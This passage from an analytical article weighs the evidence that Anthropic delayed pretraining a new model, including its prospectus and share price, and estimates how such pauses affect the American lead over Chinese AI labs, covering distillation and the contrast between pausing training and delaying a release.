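The same article contains a partial answer. In a prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did change something in its schedule. The timing also supports this, because the company disclosed the delay before November and more than a month before Amodei used it to argue for legislation.

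The filing is weaker evidence about the details. The passages that Tech Trenches quotes include no start date and only one reason, protecting the weights from theft. Amodei added alignment as a reason in November. The legal risk may also be smaller for this claim than for most, because investors typically sue when a company has hidden bad news, and exaggerating a delay would have made the company's prospects look worse than they were.

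Anthropic's share price is not a useful measure of the size of the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a major index provider was adding the shares that day, so some funds had to buy them, and readers of the prospectus had known about the delay for weeks.

Inside inspection would be much better evidence. Amodei proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, who could check when the company first scheduled the run, how it used its chips in the meantime and whether anyone broke the 14-day rule. They would have to be free to publish at least the dates. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee,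 told Nolan that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. The pauses so far have been neither predictable nor verified.

### What rivals do in the meantime

A halt at one company can also change its lead over the others. American rivals could use the six weeks to catch up with Anthropic or pass it. The effect on China is harder to work out, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models.

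The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. One way to follow is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Followers can also copy proven methods, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, or steal secrets.

The first figure comes mainly from the research group Epoch AI, which finds an average gap of about seven months. The second comes from IFP, an American think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and IFP infers from how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves 6.5, close to the gap that Epoch observes.

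The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's writer would add two months to the American lead to account for this, raising it from about seven months to about nine. Then either distillation removes only about 4 of the 13 months, or the lead without distillation would be longer than 13. The writer suspects that following a leader saves more than the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation, because distillation is only one of the ways a follower benefits. If so, and if the real gap is nine months, the American lead would be more than 15 months without the benefits of following.

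The 13-month figure also depends on each doubling of computing power corresponding to the same amount of time. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so each corresponds to a little over three months. If that holds, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk similarly argues that restrictions would be less of a setback than people expect. The argument would fail if Chinese companies were much better at using scarce chips, which the writer doubts, since American laboratories can run more experiments and good ideas spread in both directions.

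IFP had little evidence for its distillation estimate, and the practice is changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers take by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning does less to protect its coding skill, because customers can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes. If the defences hold, the Chinese laboratories might fall further behind whether or not American companies slow down.

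Even with these doubts, the estimates give a rough upper limit on the lead lost to the pauses. If every leading American company lost six weeks and the Chinese laboratories lost nothing, a lead of six and a half months would shrink by about a fifth. The real loss should be smaller because only Anthropic postponed its pretraining, its other research continued, and the Chinese laboratories will have to wait longer to learn from its next model.

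The effect of a halt on the American lead depends on whether a company pauses training or delays release. ChinaTalk expects limits on training to reduce the lead, while delays in release would probably preserve it and might widen it, because followers would have fewer new models to study. OpenAI paused training in the summer and then released Astra, so rivals soon had a new model to learn from. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so they could not learn from that one. Holding back a model is better for the American lead than pausing training, but it does much less to slow the growth of capabilities inside OpenAI, which can keep improving the unreleased model.
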